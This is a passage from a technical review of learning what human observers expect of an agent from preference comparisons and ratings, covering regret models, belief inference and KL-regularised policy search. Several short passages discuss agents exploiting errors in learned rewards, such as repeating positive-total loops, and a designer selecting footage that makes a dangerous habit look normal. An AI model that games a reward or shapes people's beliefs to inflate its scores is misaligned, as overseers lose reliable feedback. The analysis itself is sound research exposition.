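Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online, who learned to drive a delivery van around a grid and then compared short segments. After the researchers removed participants who had misunderstood the task, 50 people and 1,812 choices remained. Partial return had a cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and regret had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for chance guessing. This means that partial return typically gave a probability of 54% to the choice a person made, and regret gave 57%,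 compared with 50% for chance. Regret describes people better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Regret also led to near-optimal policies more often when there were few answers to learn from, while both models produced good policies when there were many.

The surrogate reward adds log T_H to an advantage, so a segment's score also depends on luck. Consider two people who buy the same lottery ticket, one of whom wins:

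| What people compare | Score of a segment | Winning against losing |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of rewards | People prefer winning |
| Regret | Sum of advantages | No difference, because the decision was the same |
| Expectedness | Sum of log T_H + log π_H | Losing is more expected |

If the observer is certain of the results in both segments, log T_H is 0 and only the advantages remain. Apart from a scale factor, the expectation model then becomes a regret model based on the observer's beliefs instead of the facts. This makes it somewhat less serious that participants in the driving study picked the behaviour they "preferred" rather than the one they expected. For unsurprising results, the theory predicts the same ranking from either question, as long as people expect the car's goals to match their own. It doesn't predict this agreement when a passenger expects a taxi to speed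 and dislikes it, or when the brakes fail to grip in a clip.

Both models are still in use. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats them as the two mainstream options, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains language models with negative regret as the score. *SP3O* (2026) objects that regret assumes people know or can estimate the advantage of each action. As a compromise, it proposes adding an estimate of the value of the last state and action to the partial return. The objection is weaker for expectation comparisons because A_H only has to reflect what a person thinks, and that person may be badly wrong about which action is best on ice.

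Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) come even closer to Gong and Zhang's view in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. They replace the best policy in the regret model with the policy the person thinks the agent will follow. The same action can then look good or bad depending on how capable the agent seems. For example, a short road along a cliff edge is a good choice only if the driver is skilled.

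Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three then compared clips of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence, from 46 people per group. Still, the result is direct evidence that people judge a clip with a particular agent in mind, which is an assumption behind the expected policy π_H.

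### When a program uses an advantage as a reward

If people compare regrets but a program assumes that they compare partial returns, the program learns an advantage and treats it as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked how much harm this does. Using the exact advantage does surprisingly little harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so an agent that maximises the summed advantage still learns the best policy. It also learns faster, because it gets immediate feedback on each choice.

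A problem arises when the program has only an estimate of the advantage, because the comparisons don't determine the constant. If the estimate is too high, a loop, meaning a path that leads back to where it began, may have a positive total, and the agent can repeat it forever to collect more reward. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task even where continuing would be better. Using the estimate as a reward gave a different result from taking the action with the highest estimated advantage in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 73 of those 75 runs, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better.

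Explicable policy search also sums something like an advantage, but it does so deliberately, because the KL divergence between trajectory distributions contains the sum of log π_H. Loops pose the same danger, however. With discrete states and actions, the exact u_H is the logarithm of a probability and never rises above 0, so the surrogate alone cannot make a loop increase the return, but a learned and normalised u_H is not guaranteed to stay at or below 0. Knox and colleagues found that including steps after the end of the task moved the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

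Hejna and colleagues avoid the problem by not learning a reward. They write the regret model in terms of log π and fit a policy directly to people's choices. The probabilities of a policy's actions must sum to 1, which fixes the constant. On simulated robot-arm tasks with image inputs, their method matched an approach based on reinforcement learning and ran 1.6 times as fast. The same procedure could learn π_H from expectation comparisons if the observer takes results for granted. It would not be enough for an observer who is surprised by results, because it has no log T_H term.

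Even with the constant fixed, many surrogate rewards can fit a limited set of answers equally well, and the learned one may give a high value to behaviour that the observer has never seen. Hejna and colleagues point out the same problem with policies, since many can fit the same answers equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data.

### How the program learns it

The surrogate in Gong and Zhang's experiments is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units each. It takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and log standard deviation of a normal distribution over the reward. The program clips this reward before normalising it.

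The program selects pairs to show the observer for which its predictions are uncertain, since an answer it can already predict adds little information. This does not always find the most useful question. A predicted chance of 50% can mean that the network has learned too little, but it can also mean that the two segments are equally expected, in which case another answer adds almost nothing.

The program stores the agent's past steps and reuses them to improve the policy. Each refit changes the surrogate rewards for these steps, so the program recalculates them each time. Without this relabelling, the agent would learn from a mixture of old and new estimates of what the observer expects.

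The two experiments tested different parts of this procedure. In the navigation tasks, the answers came from a synthetic observer whose beliefs Gong and Zhang had written. These tasks can show whether the network recovers expectations when the answers follow a known model, but not whether people choose in proportion to probability. The driving study used real people. According to the main paper, a program actively selected the pairs they compared, but according to the appendix, the researchers selected them by hand to cover situations such as braking and immediate steering. The study is therefore weak evidence for automatic selection.

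Pictures of the learned surrogates for the navigation tasks show considerable uncertainty, and Gong and Zhang conclude that the function is "not ideal for guiding policy search" on its own. Agents trained only on rewards learned from the comparisons had average returns of 75, 23, −51 and 27 on the four tasks, with large variations between runs. Gong and Zhang attribute this to the fact that it is hard to work out which steps deserve credit when rewards are sparse or delayed. The undetermined constant may also have contributed, since it can lead an agent to finish too early or too late, but the published results do not separate the two causes.

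## False beliefs behind the answers

A person who wrongly thinks brakes grip on a sleety road will pick the clip in which the car brakes. A program has to remove the effect of this false belief from the answer if it is meant to learn what the person really wants, but keep that effect if it is meant to make the car behave as the person expects.

In explicable policy search, the surrogate reward u_H captures whatever shapes people's answers, so it includes the effects of their beliefs without identifying those beliefs. Researchers who want the true reward have to model the beliefs, and their work shows which influences u_H may contain, including unwanted ones.

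### Noise and systematic error

The usual model of human error is noisy rationality, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how reliable the person is. The Bradley–Terry model has this form and makes mistakes most common between nearly equal options. According to *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, noisy rationality is popular mainly because simple models of people keep the learning problem tractable.

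The objection is that many human errors are systematic. They always push in the same direction, so they don't average out over many answers as random errors do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods.

Take again the observer who thinks braking would bring a return of 10 and steering away a return of 8. With β = 1, this person picks braking 88% of the time. Suppose that on real sleet braking brings only 5, which is 3 less than steering. A program that assumes the person knows this can explain the 88% only if braking is worth 2 more than steering to the person. It therefore infers that the person values braking in itself, by 5 points. More answers would only make this estimate more certain.

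Explicable policy search avoids this mistake because it places the noise around the observer's beliefs, so someone who trusts the brakes and expects the car to use them counts as sensible. But other systematic errors have nothing to do with beliefs about the agent. The B-Pref benchmark, for example, simulates people who give more weight to what they saw last. Such a person may pick a clip with an ordinary ending because they have forgotten its bizarre start, and u_H then gives bizarre starts too high a value. The same person would still be surprised by a bizarre start if they were in the passenger seat. Explicable behaviour should reflect false beliefs but not slips in answering, and the comparisons alone don't show which is which. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* points out that B-Pref uses no human data, so its simulations don't show how large the problem is.

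### Estimating a belief and a reward together

Gong and Zhang tried to separate beliefs from wants in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020), two years before their paper on explicable policy search. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. It sensibly cleans everything except the living room, and a user who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating. The same user might give a high rating to a robot stuck in the living room and slowly cleaning it, if they think it is designed to clean one room at a time.

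Their method, GeReL (short for Generalized Reward Learning), takes a set of robot runs and a person's ratings of them, and estimates both the person's reward function and the believed dynamics. It assumes that the person works out how the robot ought to act, given their own reward and beliefs, and then rates how well each run matches:

predicted rating = highest rating × (∏ₜ π_H(aₜ | sₜ))^(1/n)

Here n is the number of steps, so the second factor is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the expected policy gives to the robot's actions. If three actions have probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.4 and the predicted rating is 4 out of 10. An ordinary average would give 5.7, so a single unexpected action lowers the rating more under this formula.

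This formula measures how expected the robot's choices are, although GeReL is meant to find out what people want. The logarithm of the rating is the average of log π_H per step plus a constant, and log π_H is one of the two terms in u_H. Averaging also keeps a single unlikely step from counting as more expected than ten likely ones, as it can in the comparison model. With this formula, ten steps, each with probability 0.8, get a rating of 8, and one step with probability 0.2 gets a 2.

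The formula leaves out log T_H, so a surprising result lowers the rating only if the robot then does something the person finds odd. The rating also drops when the robot has several equally good actions. If there are two at every step, each has probability 0.5, and a flawless run gets only 5 out of 10.

GeReL starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before anyone has given a rating. It models the reward as a weighted sum of state features, with a normal prior on the weights. The believed dynamics give a distribution over next states for each state and action, and each of these has a Dirichlet prior, which is a distribution over probability distributions. GeReL also assumes that the actual ratings are normally distributed around the predicted ones.

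In principle, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of every combination of reward and belief. In practice the calculation is too hard, because each combination implies a different expected policy. Gong and Zhang therefore use *variational inference*, which takes a simpler distribution q and adjusts it until it resembles the true answer. The program maximises

E_q[ log p(ratings | reward, belief) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

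The left-hand term is high when q favours combinations that predict the ratings well, and the KL term keeps q from straying far from the prior without good reason. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It draws several combinations of reward and belief from q.
2. For each one, it works out the policy the person would expect and the ratings the person would give.
3. It compares these with the real ratings and shifts q towards the combinations that did well, taking the prior into account.

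### Reversed controls and a coffee robot

Gong and Zhang tested GeReL on a 7×7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. In one version, the simulated person thought the robot's "up" action moved it down and its "down" action moved it up. In another, the person had all four directions mixed up. They compared GeReL with a version of it that fixed the believed dynamics at the true ones, and with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from demonstrations and also assumes correct beliefs. The third comparison was with a variant of SERD, an earlier algorithm that estimates rewards and dynamics together.

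| Method | Reward error, reversed / mixed up | Expected-policy error, reversed / mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 / 12.61 | 0.11 / 0.23 |
| SERD variant | 16.43 / 17.62 | 0.47 / 0.63 |
| GeReL, beliefs assumed correct | 26.72 / 23.96 | 1.46 / 1.43 |
| Maximum entropy, beliefs assumed correct | 23.32 / 28.02 | 1.68 / 1.55 |

The reward error is the distance between the learned and true rewards, and the policy error is the KL divergence between the estimated and true expected policies. With reversed controls, the methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true reward. A person who wants the robot at the top, and thinks "down" moves it up, gives high ratings to runs that use "down". A method that assumes the person knows what "down" really does infers that they want the robot at the bottom.

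The policy errors matter more than the reward errors for explicable behaviour, and the gap is even wider for them. A surrogate fitted directly to the answers wouldn't make this particular mistake, because it uses no dynamics to interpret them. The simulated ratings came from a known reward and a known false belief, so the grid shows that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but not whether people rate robots this way.

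Gong and Zhang then tested the method with people. In the task, a robot fetches coffee from a café and can carry an umbrella when it rains, but it may spill the coffee if it does. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others saw a plainer mobile robot. Gong and Zhang set the dynamics so that the humanoid was *less* likely to spill. They recruited 20 people for each robot and kept 12, after removing those who answered too quickly or failed a check.

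Before seeing the robot at work, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

So participants believed the spill risk was higher for the humanoid, when it was actually higher for the mobile robot, and they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. They then rated seven runs. From these ratings alone, GeReL estimated that people saw a higher spill risk for the humanoid and cared more about it getting wet, which matched what participants had said. The version that assumed correct beliefs estimated that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet.

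This reversal probably comes from the true spill risks. If an umbrella seldom makes the humanoid spill, a slight dislike of wet robots is enough to explain why people want it to use one. Only a strong dislike would explain the same preference for the mobile robot if an umbrella often makes it spill.

The study supports GeReL only weakly. It compares two small groups, and the method had to get two directions right, which random guessing would do one time in four. But the study does show that a robot's appearance may be enough to create a false belief, and that ignoring the belief can reverse a conclusion about what people want.

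### Reading beliefs from what people do

GeReL has to estimate reward and belief at once. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) made the problem easier by giving people tasks with known goals and watching them act. Given a player's goal, the program can search for beliefs about the controls that would make the player's actions sensible.

They assume that a person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

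Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], with s′ drawn from T_H(· | s, a)

R is the known reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and the average uses the believed dynamics instead of the true ones. The program adjusts T_H until the observed actions become probable. Ordinary methods for learning dynamics use records of what happened after each action, but this program must infer what the player thought would happen.

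Behaviour on a single task isn't enough to identify a player's beliefs, because many beliefs fit it. If every task had the same target, the belief that any key leads straight to the target would explain the data as well as any other. Reddy and colleagues suggest collecting behaviour on several tasks, since the same belief then has to explain all of them. They also suggest assuming that the player believes each key does something that some key really does, so the player may think "left" moves right but not that it jumps across the map. In a grid with 49 possible targets, adding tasks made the estimated beliefs more accurate. The assumption about keys helped when the player's confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place.

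In another simulation, the player ignored inertia and thought the keys set the speed directly, and the program recovered this belief correctly. Reddy and colleagues also used an estimated belief to learn an unknown reward from misguided behaviour. This worked much better than a variant of SERD that had to learn the belief and the reward together, which suggests that it is better to learn one of them separately where possible.

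They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Players crashed often, and the program found that their actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. It then used this estimate to infer where the player seemed to expect each key press to send the craft, and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

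Reddy and colleagues take this as evidence that the estimated belief is accurate, since nobody can check it against what a player actually believed. But the help also slowed the craft by 30% on average, which might make landing easier whatever the player believes. A player who reacts slowly would also look like one who believes the game is slow. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because planning is hard.

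The cause of a player's crash matters if the player later watches an agent play. Someone who crashes because of slow fingers may still know how a good landing looks and would expect one from a machine, while someone who misjudges gravity would not. Expectation comparisons avoid this problem because the questions are about the agent itself.

### Beliefs about the agent's ability

A labeller, a person who answers comparison questions to train an agent, may be right about the road and the brakes but wrong about how the car will be driven. In the cliff-road example by Dandekar and colleagues, the labeller sees a car drive the short road perfectly and prefers this clip to one of a longer, safer road. The trained car goes over the edge if it makes a small mistake in copying the clip or drives badly after the clip ends.

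Their belief-based model of an answer uses π_b, the policy that the labeller thinks the agent will follow after training:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(B₁ − B₂))), where B = Σₜ γᵗ A^(π_b)(sₜ, aₜ)

The advantage A^(π_b) measures how good an action is if the agent follows π_b afterwards. For training an agent to do well, the ideal belief is the one that leads people to give the answers that produce the best policy possible from the available clips, and this is often not the belief that the agent will be perfect.

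Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from a wrong belief. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 2, the loss is at most 20. If the labeller makes several such errors, δ is the largest of them. The proof assumes noiseless answers, single-step clips, and a policy that can store a separate action for every state and follows every answer. A neural network doesn't meet this last condition, because changing its action in one state can change its actions in others.

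The bound is sound only if the ideal belief also gives the true values of the trained policy's actions. The definition doesn't require this, because any belief that leads to the best trainable policy counts as ideal, and δ is the distance to the nearest one. Suppose the cliff road is worth 1 if the car succeeds and −1 if it falls, and the safe road is worth 0. A labeller who gives the car a 51% chance of success and one who gives it a 100% chance both choose the cliff road, so both can have an ideal belief. A labeller who gives it a 49% chance chooses the safe road. The nearest ideal belief is a chance just above 50%, which changes the value of the cliff road by only about 0.02, so with γ = 0.9 the formula gives a maximum loss of about 0.2. But if the trained car would always succeed, the actual loss is close to 1.

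In a simulated test on a grid with cliffs, the agent sometimes acted at random, regardless of what it had learned. A simulated labeller assumed a rate for these random actions and compared trajectories based on that assumption.

| How often the agent acts at random | Return if the labeller assumes perfect control | Return if the labeller is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
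| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

The correct belief helps a clumsy agent because the labeller steers it away from the cliffs. But at 10%, the correct belief does worse than assuming perfect control, and this loss is larger than the gain at 30% or 50%. Dandekar and colleagues say that the highest returns "generally" go with the most accurate beliefs, which is fair, but assuming a perfect agent isn't a bad default in this grid.

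Explicable policy search instead looks for the policy that people expect. If a passenger thinks the car is too clumsy for the cliff road, they expect it to take the safe road, however well it can actually drive.

### Changing what people believe

So far the programs have taken beliefs as given. In the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues, people who had watched a crash favoured more cautious driving than people who had watched safe driving, which shows that one short video can change the answers.

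Of the 259 people who took part, 146 passed the attention checks and other filters, and the researchers then removed eight at random to make the three groups equal in size. A test across all three groups gave p = 0.033. Cliff's delta between the crash group and the safe-driving group was 0.31. This means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the probability that the person who saw the crash answered more cautiously is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person did. According to ratings by the language model GPT-4, the crash group's written comments about the car also showed more concern about safety. This suggests that the video worked by changing what people thought the car could do.

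Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limits, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of questions. They insist the footage be representative. Leaving out the agent's failures would be manipulation, because it would steer labellers' answers by misleading them.

Changeable beliefs complicate explicable policy search because every clip in a comparison also shows the viewer what the agent does, and the early clips come from an agent that has barely started to learn. Someone who has watched a car swerve in fifty clips may come to expect swerving, unlike a passenger who has seen none of them. In the coffee study, Gong and Zhang showed only seven runs so that participants would not improve their understanding as they went along. Reddy and colleagues assume that beliefs stay fixed, which they consider reasonable for people who have already practised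 with a system. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* calls such static models unrealistic because people keep learning as they interact with an agent.

An agent's explicability score can rise without any change in its behaviour if the observer comes to expect what the agent already does. Representative footage would teach the observer how the agent really behaves, but a designer could also select footage that makes a dangerous habit look normal, and the score would still rise.

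### What behaviour cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't infer what a person wants from their behaviour alone, even if we know that behaviour completely. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An outsider sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and any reward function can produce that policy when paired with the right planner.

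A driver who always brakes may be acting sensibly on a desire to brake, may hate braking but always do the opposite of what would be sensible, or may want nothing and brake out of habit. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest description doesn't rule out the silly ones, if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the perverse driver is about as simple as the sensible one. The driver with no wants is among the simplest descriptions. A realistic account of human biases is probably much longer, though they argue this informally and do not prove it. They conclude that a program needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable that it cannot learn from observation.

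Gong and Zhang reply that the proof applies only when the planner is unknown. GeReL specifies the planner by assuming that people plan sensibly given their beliefs and give ratings by a set formula. Gong and Zhang accept that the answer still isn't unique and that their priors favour some answers over others.

The reply is correct about the theorem, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may be going by the odds, in which case she expects to win and wants the money, or by Bob's manner, in which case she expects to lose and wants to flatter him by letting him win. Alice is rational and takes the same action in both cases, and only her belief and her reward differ.

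The coffee robot has the same ambiguity. Suppose one person thinks an umbrella causes a spill half the time and counts a spill as a loss of 4. Another thinks it causes one a fifth of the time and counts a spill as a loss of 10. The expected loss is 2 for both, so they want the same behaviour from the robot. GeReL may also understate this uncertainty because its simplified distribution q treats the reward and the belief as independent, so q cannot represent a believed risk that is higher when the loss is smaller.

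Extra information can help separate what people believe from what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could watch Alice when she knows Bob's cards, so that her belief is no longer in doubt. Reddy and colleagues instead use tasks with known rewards and infer people's beliefs from how they act.

Expectation comparisons have an advantage here over ratings of choices because they can cover results. A researcher could show both people two clips in which the robot takes the umbrella, one ending with a spill and one without, and ask which they expect more. The choices are identical, so π_H cancels and only T_H remains. Under the comparison model, one person picks the spill half the time and the other a fifth of the time. This works only if they answer according to what they expect, since both would surely *prefer* the clip without the spill.

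Much of the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for explicable policy search. The sensible driver, the perverse driver and the driver with no wants all brake, so an observer who expects any of them expects braking. The method requires the policy the observer expects and the dynamics the observer believes in, but not the reasons behind them. The reasons start to matter when the task changes, because the three drivers might then behave differently.

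### Expectations behind a written reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, try to infer a user's expectations from a reward function the user has already written. They reason that a user writes a reward because, in the user's own model of the robot, maximising it leads to the right outcome. If that model is wrong, the reward may lead to a different outcome.

Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example in which a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user confuses the two. The user therefore writes a reward that makes the robot press the unsafe switch. Any reward that makes it press the safe one would look wrong to the user. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that works in both the user's model and the real one. Their proof relies on rewards being attached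 to actions and on the robot being unable to act once it has reached an end state. If the user could reward arrival in the safe state directly, the same reward would work in both models.

The method handles two kinds of expectation: states the robot must visit and states it must avoid. If some optimal policy in the user's model passes through a state, the user cannot want the robot to avoid that state, or they would have written a different reward. If the user wants the robot to visit a state, every optimal policy in that model must pass through it. These rules give a list of candidate states for each kind of expectation, and each list may include states that don't belong on it. The program then searches for a policy that satisfies all the candidate expectations under the true dynamics. If it finds none, it queries the user about the states that prevent such a policy.

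The program needed few questions in simulated grid worlds. The highest average was about 14, in an 11×11 grid. A simplified version of an existing method, which infers a reward and asks no questions, violated between about one and six expectations on average. The simulation supplied the answers, so nobody has shown that people could answer such questions reliably. The program also needs the user's model of the robot as an input. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite GeReL and work by Reddy and colleagues as possible ways to learn this model.

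Mechergui and Sreedharan treat an expectation as an outcome that the user wants, which the robot should bring about in the real world even if its actions look wrong. Their robot presses the switch that the user wrongly thinks is unsafe, but the explicability score favours the other switch. If the user gives probability 0.95 to the robot pressing the switch they expect, and 0.95 to each switch doing what they think it does, then pressing the expected switch scores log 0.95 + log 0.05 = −3.05, because only the result is surprising. Pressing the truly safe switch scores 2 × log 0.05 = −5.99, because both the choice and the result are surprising. The safe switch scores higher overall only if the task reward favours it by more than 2.94 times the reconciliation weight λ.

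## Searching for a policy that serves both task and expectation

The reconciliation weight λ determines how much task reward an agent gives up to avoid surprising the observer. Gong and Zhang build it into a single objective, in which the agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r_A(sₜ, aₜ) + λ × ( u_H(sₜ, aₜ) + H_T(sₜ, aₜ) + H_π(sₜ) ) ) ]

H_π is the *policy entropy*, the randomness of the agent's choice in a state. H_T is the *environment entropy*, the randomness of an action's outcome under the true dynamics. The bracketed expression after λ is the four-term explicability score, with u_H replacing the two terms that describe the observer.

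The KL divergence has no discount factor, but Gong and Zhang apply one, γ, to every term so that the agent can treat the terms as a single reward per step. They call the result an approximation. With γ = 0.9, a surprise penalty of 2.30 at the first step would be 0.80 if the surprise came ten steps later, so an agent that has to do something odd has a slight reason to delay it.

### The two routes, solved

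In the two-route example, the observer expects the detour with probability 0.9 and the short route with probability 0.1, and is right about the dynamics. Suppose the short route is worth 10 to the agent and the detour 9. The best policy is then

π(route) = π_H(route) × exp(r(route) / λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, contains a short proof of the general formula. It sets the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and the solution is unique because the KL term makes the objective strictly concave.

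At λ = 1, the short route has a weight of 0.1 × e¹⁰ = 2,203 and the detour has a weight of 0.9 × e⁹ = 7,293, so the agent takes the short route 23% of the time.

| λ | Share of short route | Average task reward | Explicability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.00 | −2.30 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 9.86 | −1.58 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 9.45 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 23% | 9.23 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 15% | 9.15 | −0.01 |
| Very large | 10% | 9.10 | 0 |

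Most of the change happens below λ = 1. The detour becomes the more common choice at about λ = 0.46, and raising λ beyond 2 hardly increases explicability.

The effect of these values of λ depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer had written the same rewards as 1,000 and 900, an agent with λ = 2 would take the short route almost every time. Multiplying all rewards by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when the objective also contains entropy, as Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*.

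The formula extends to tasks with many steps. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give a version for any agent that pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With the expected policy as the reference, it becomes

π(a | s) = π_H(a | s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

Here Q and V combine the task reward with all future penalties for surprise, including those for surprising results. In each state, the agent starts from what the observer expects and shifts towards actions that are better in the long run, shifting further when λ is small.

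### The same formula in language models

Developers use nearly the same objective when they train language models on human feedback. A model writes a response y to a prompt x, and the training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, which researchers adapted to language models from 2019 on. If β is λ and π_ref is π_H, the best policy has the same form as in the two-route example. A language model only appends words to a text, so there are no dynamics to be wrong about and the terms with T_A and T_H drop out.

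However, the two methods use people's comparisons to learn different parts of the formula. Language-model training learns the reward r from them, while the developer already has the reference policy and can compute its probabilities exactly. In explicable policy search, the designer writes the reward, and the method has to learn the reference policy from the comparisons.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers add the KL penalty because a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit errors in that reward. A larger β reduces this risk by keeping the model closer to a known policy, whereas a larger λ increases the risk from error by making the agent depend more on u_H, an estimate fitted to a limited number of answers. Clipping u_H limits how much the agent can gain from any one error, but nothing keeps the agent close to a trusted policy.

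### Does the agent seek out randomness?

Gong and Zhang regard environment entropy as the most distinctive part of their objective. They write that it encourages the agent to prefer places where results are more random. They reason that the agent's choices matter less there, so its trajectory is more likely to match the observer's expectation even if its policy doesn't.

The term does reward randomness, but u_H contains log T_H, which averages out lower in random places. Together the two make minus the KL divergence between the true and believed dynamics:

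E[ log T_H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ] + H_T(sₜ, aₜ) = −KL(T_A ‖ T_H)

Take a drone that holds its course with probability 0.95 in calm air and 0.5 in gusty air:

| True conditions | What the observer believes | Environment entropy | Average log T_H | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Gusty | Gusty | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Gusty | Calm | 0.69 | −1.52 | −0.83 |
| Calm | Gusty | 0.20 | −0.69 | −0.49 |

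The full score favours places where the observer's beliefs are correct, and among these it does not favour gusty air over calm air. The drone loses points in either kind of air if the observer is wrong. The pull towards randomness exists only if u_H stays fixed while the entropy changes, but an exact u_H would change with the entropy.

The argument that choices matter less where outcomes are random also assumes that the observer cannot see the actions. In strong gusts, such an observer may not be able to tell whether the drone tilted left or right. But Gong and Zhang assume that the observer sees the tilt itself, so an unexpected tilt lowers the score as much in a gale as in still air.

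A learned u_H won't cancel the environment entropy exactly, particularly after normalisation, so some pull towards randomness may remain. The program's estimate of the entropy is also doubtful. Its model of the true dynamics outputs a mean and a spread for the next state, and the entropy depends only on the spread. But Gong and Zhang say they train this model to minimise the squared error of its predictions. If the program measures that error at the mean, training never adjusts the spread, and if it uses random samples, training shrinks the spread towards zero.

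### The search itself

To find the policy, Gong and Zhang use soft actor-critic, an algorithm that *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) still describes as one of the most popular of the decade. It maximises reward plus α times the policy entropy, where α is called the *temperature*. One neural network, the *actor*, is the policy. Another, the *critic*, estimates Q(s, a), the return that follows an action, including later entropy bonuses. Training alternates between two updates:

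- The critic moves towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) over the actor's choices there.
- The actor moves towards a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / α).

In practice, the algorithm uses two critics, because a single one tends to overestimate values, and a slowly changing copy of each to keep training stable. With the actor, that makes five networks, as *SACn* (2025) explains. The algorithm can learn from data collected under earlier policies, so the agent needs fewer new trials.

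Explicable policy search fits into this scheme if the reward at each step is r_A + λ(u_H + H_T) and the temperature is λ. In the two-route example with λ = 2, a temperature of 1 instead of 2 would cut the share of the short route from 15% to 3%. Haarnoja and colleagues also offer a version that adjusts the temperature automatically to reach a target entropy, so λ would no longer determine the temperature. Gong and Zhang took their settings from a public implementation and do not say whether they set the temperature to λ.

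The program also refits its model of the true dynamics in every round. It uses this model only to estimate the environment entropy, because soft actor-critic learns from stored experience and doesn't plan with a model.

### Four navigation tasks

Gong and Zhang tested the search on four simulated tasks, D1 to D4. In each, the agent starts in the upper left corner of a 7×7 area and moves by choosing a speed and an angle, and random noise disturbs every move. The agent receives 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling into a pit and −1 for every step, plus a further reward for progress towards the goal. The simulated observer has the same reward function as the agent and is wrong only about the dynamics.

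| Task | Layout | Truth | What the observer believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Goal in the upper right corner, pit near the direct path | Noise is the same everywhere | The agent moves less steadily near the pit and may fall in |
| D2 | As D1, with the pit one block lower and a way round on either side | As D1 | As D1 |
| D3 | Goal in the lower right corner, with an icy road along the top, a sandy road down the left and an impassable block between them; the pit is at the far end of the ice | The agent is good on ice and easily gets stuck on sand | The agent slips on ice, may fall into the pit, and copes well with sand |
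| D4 | As D3 | The agent is good on ice and slow on sand, but can cross it | As D3 |

Three other agents served as baselines. The first used soft actor-critic on the task reward alone. The second learned only from the expectation comparisons, using a standard method for reinforcement learning from human preferences. The third used policy shaping, which learns one policy from the task reward and another from the comparisons, then multiplies them. The table gives averages over 100 runs of each agent, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is the published explicability score minus the return.

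| Task | Agent | Return | Published score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
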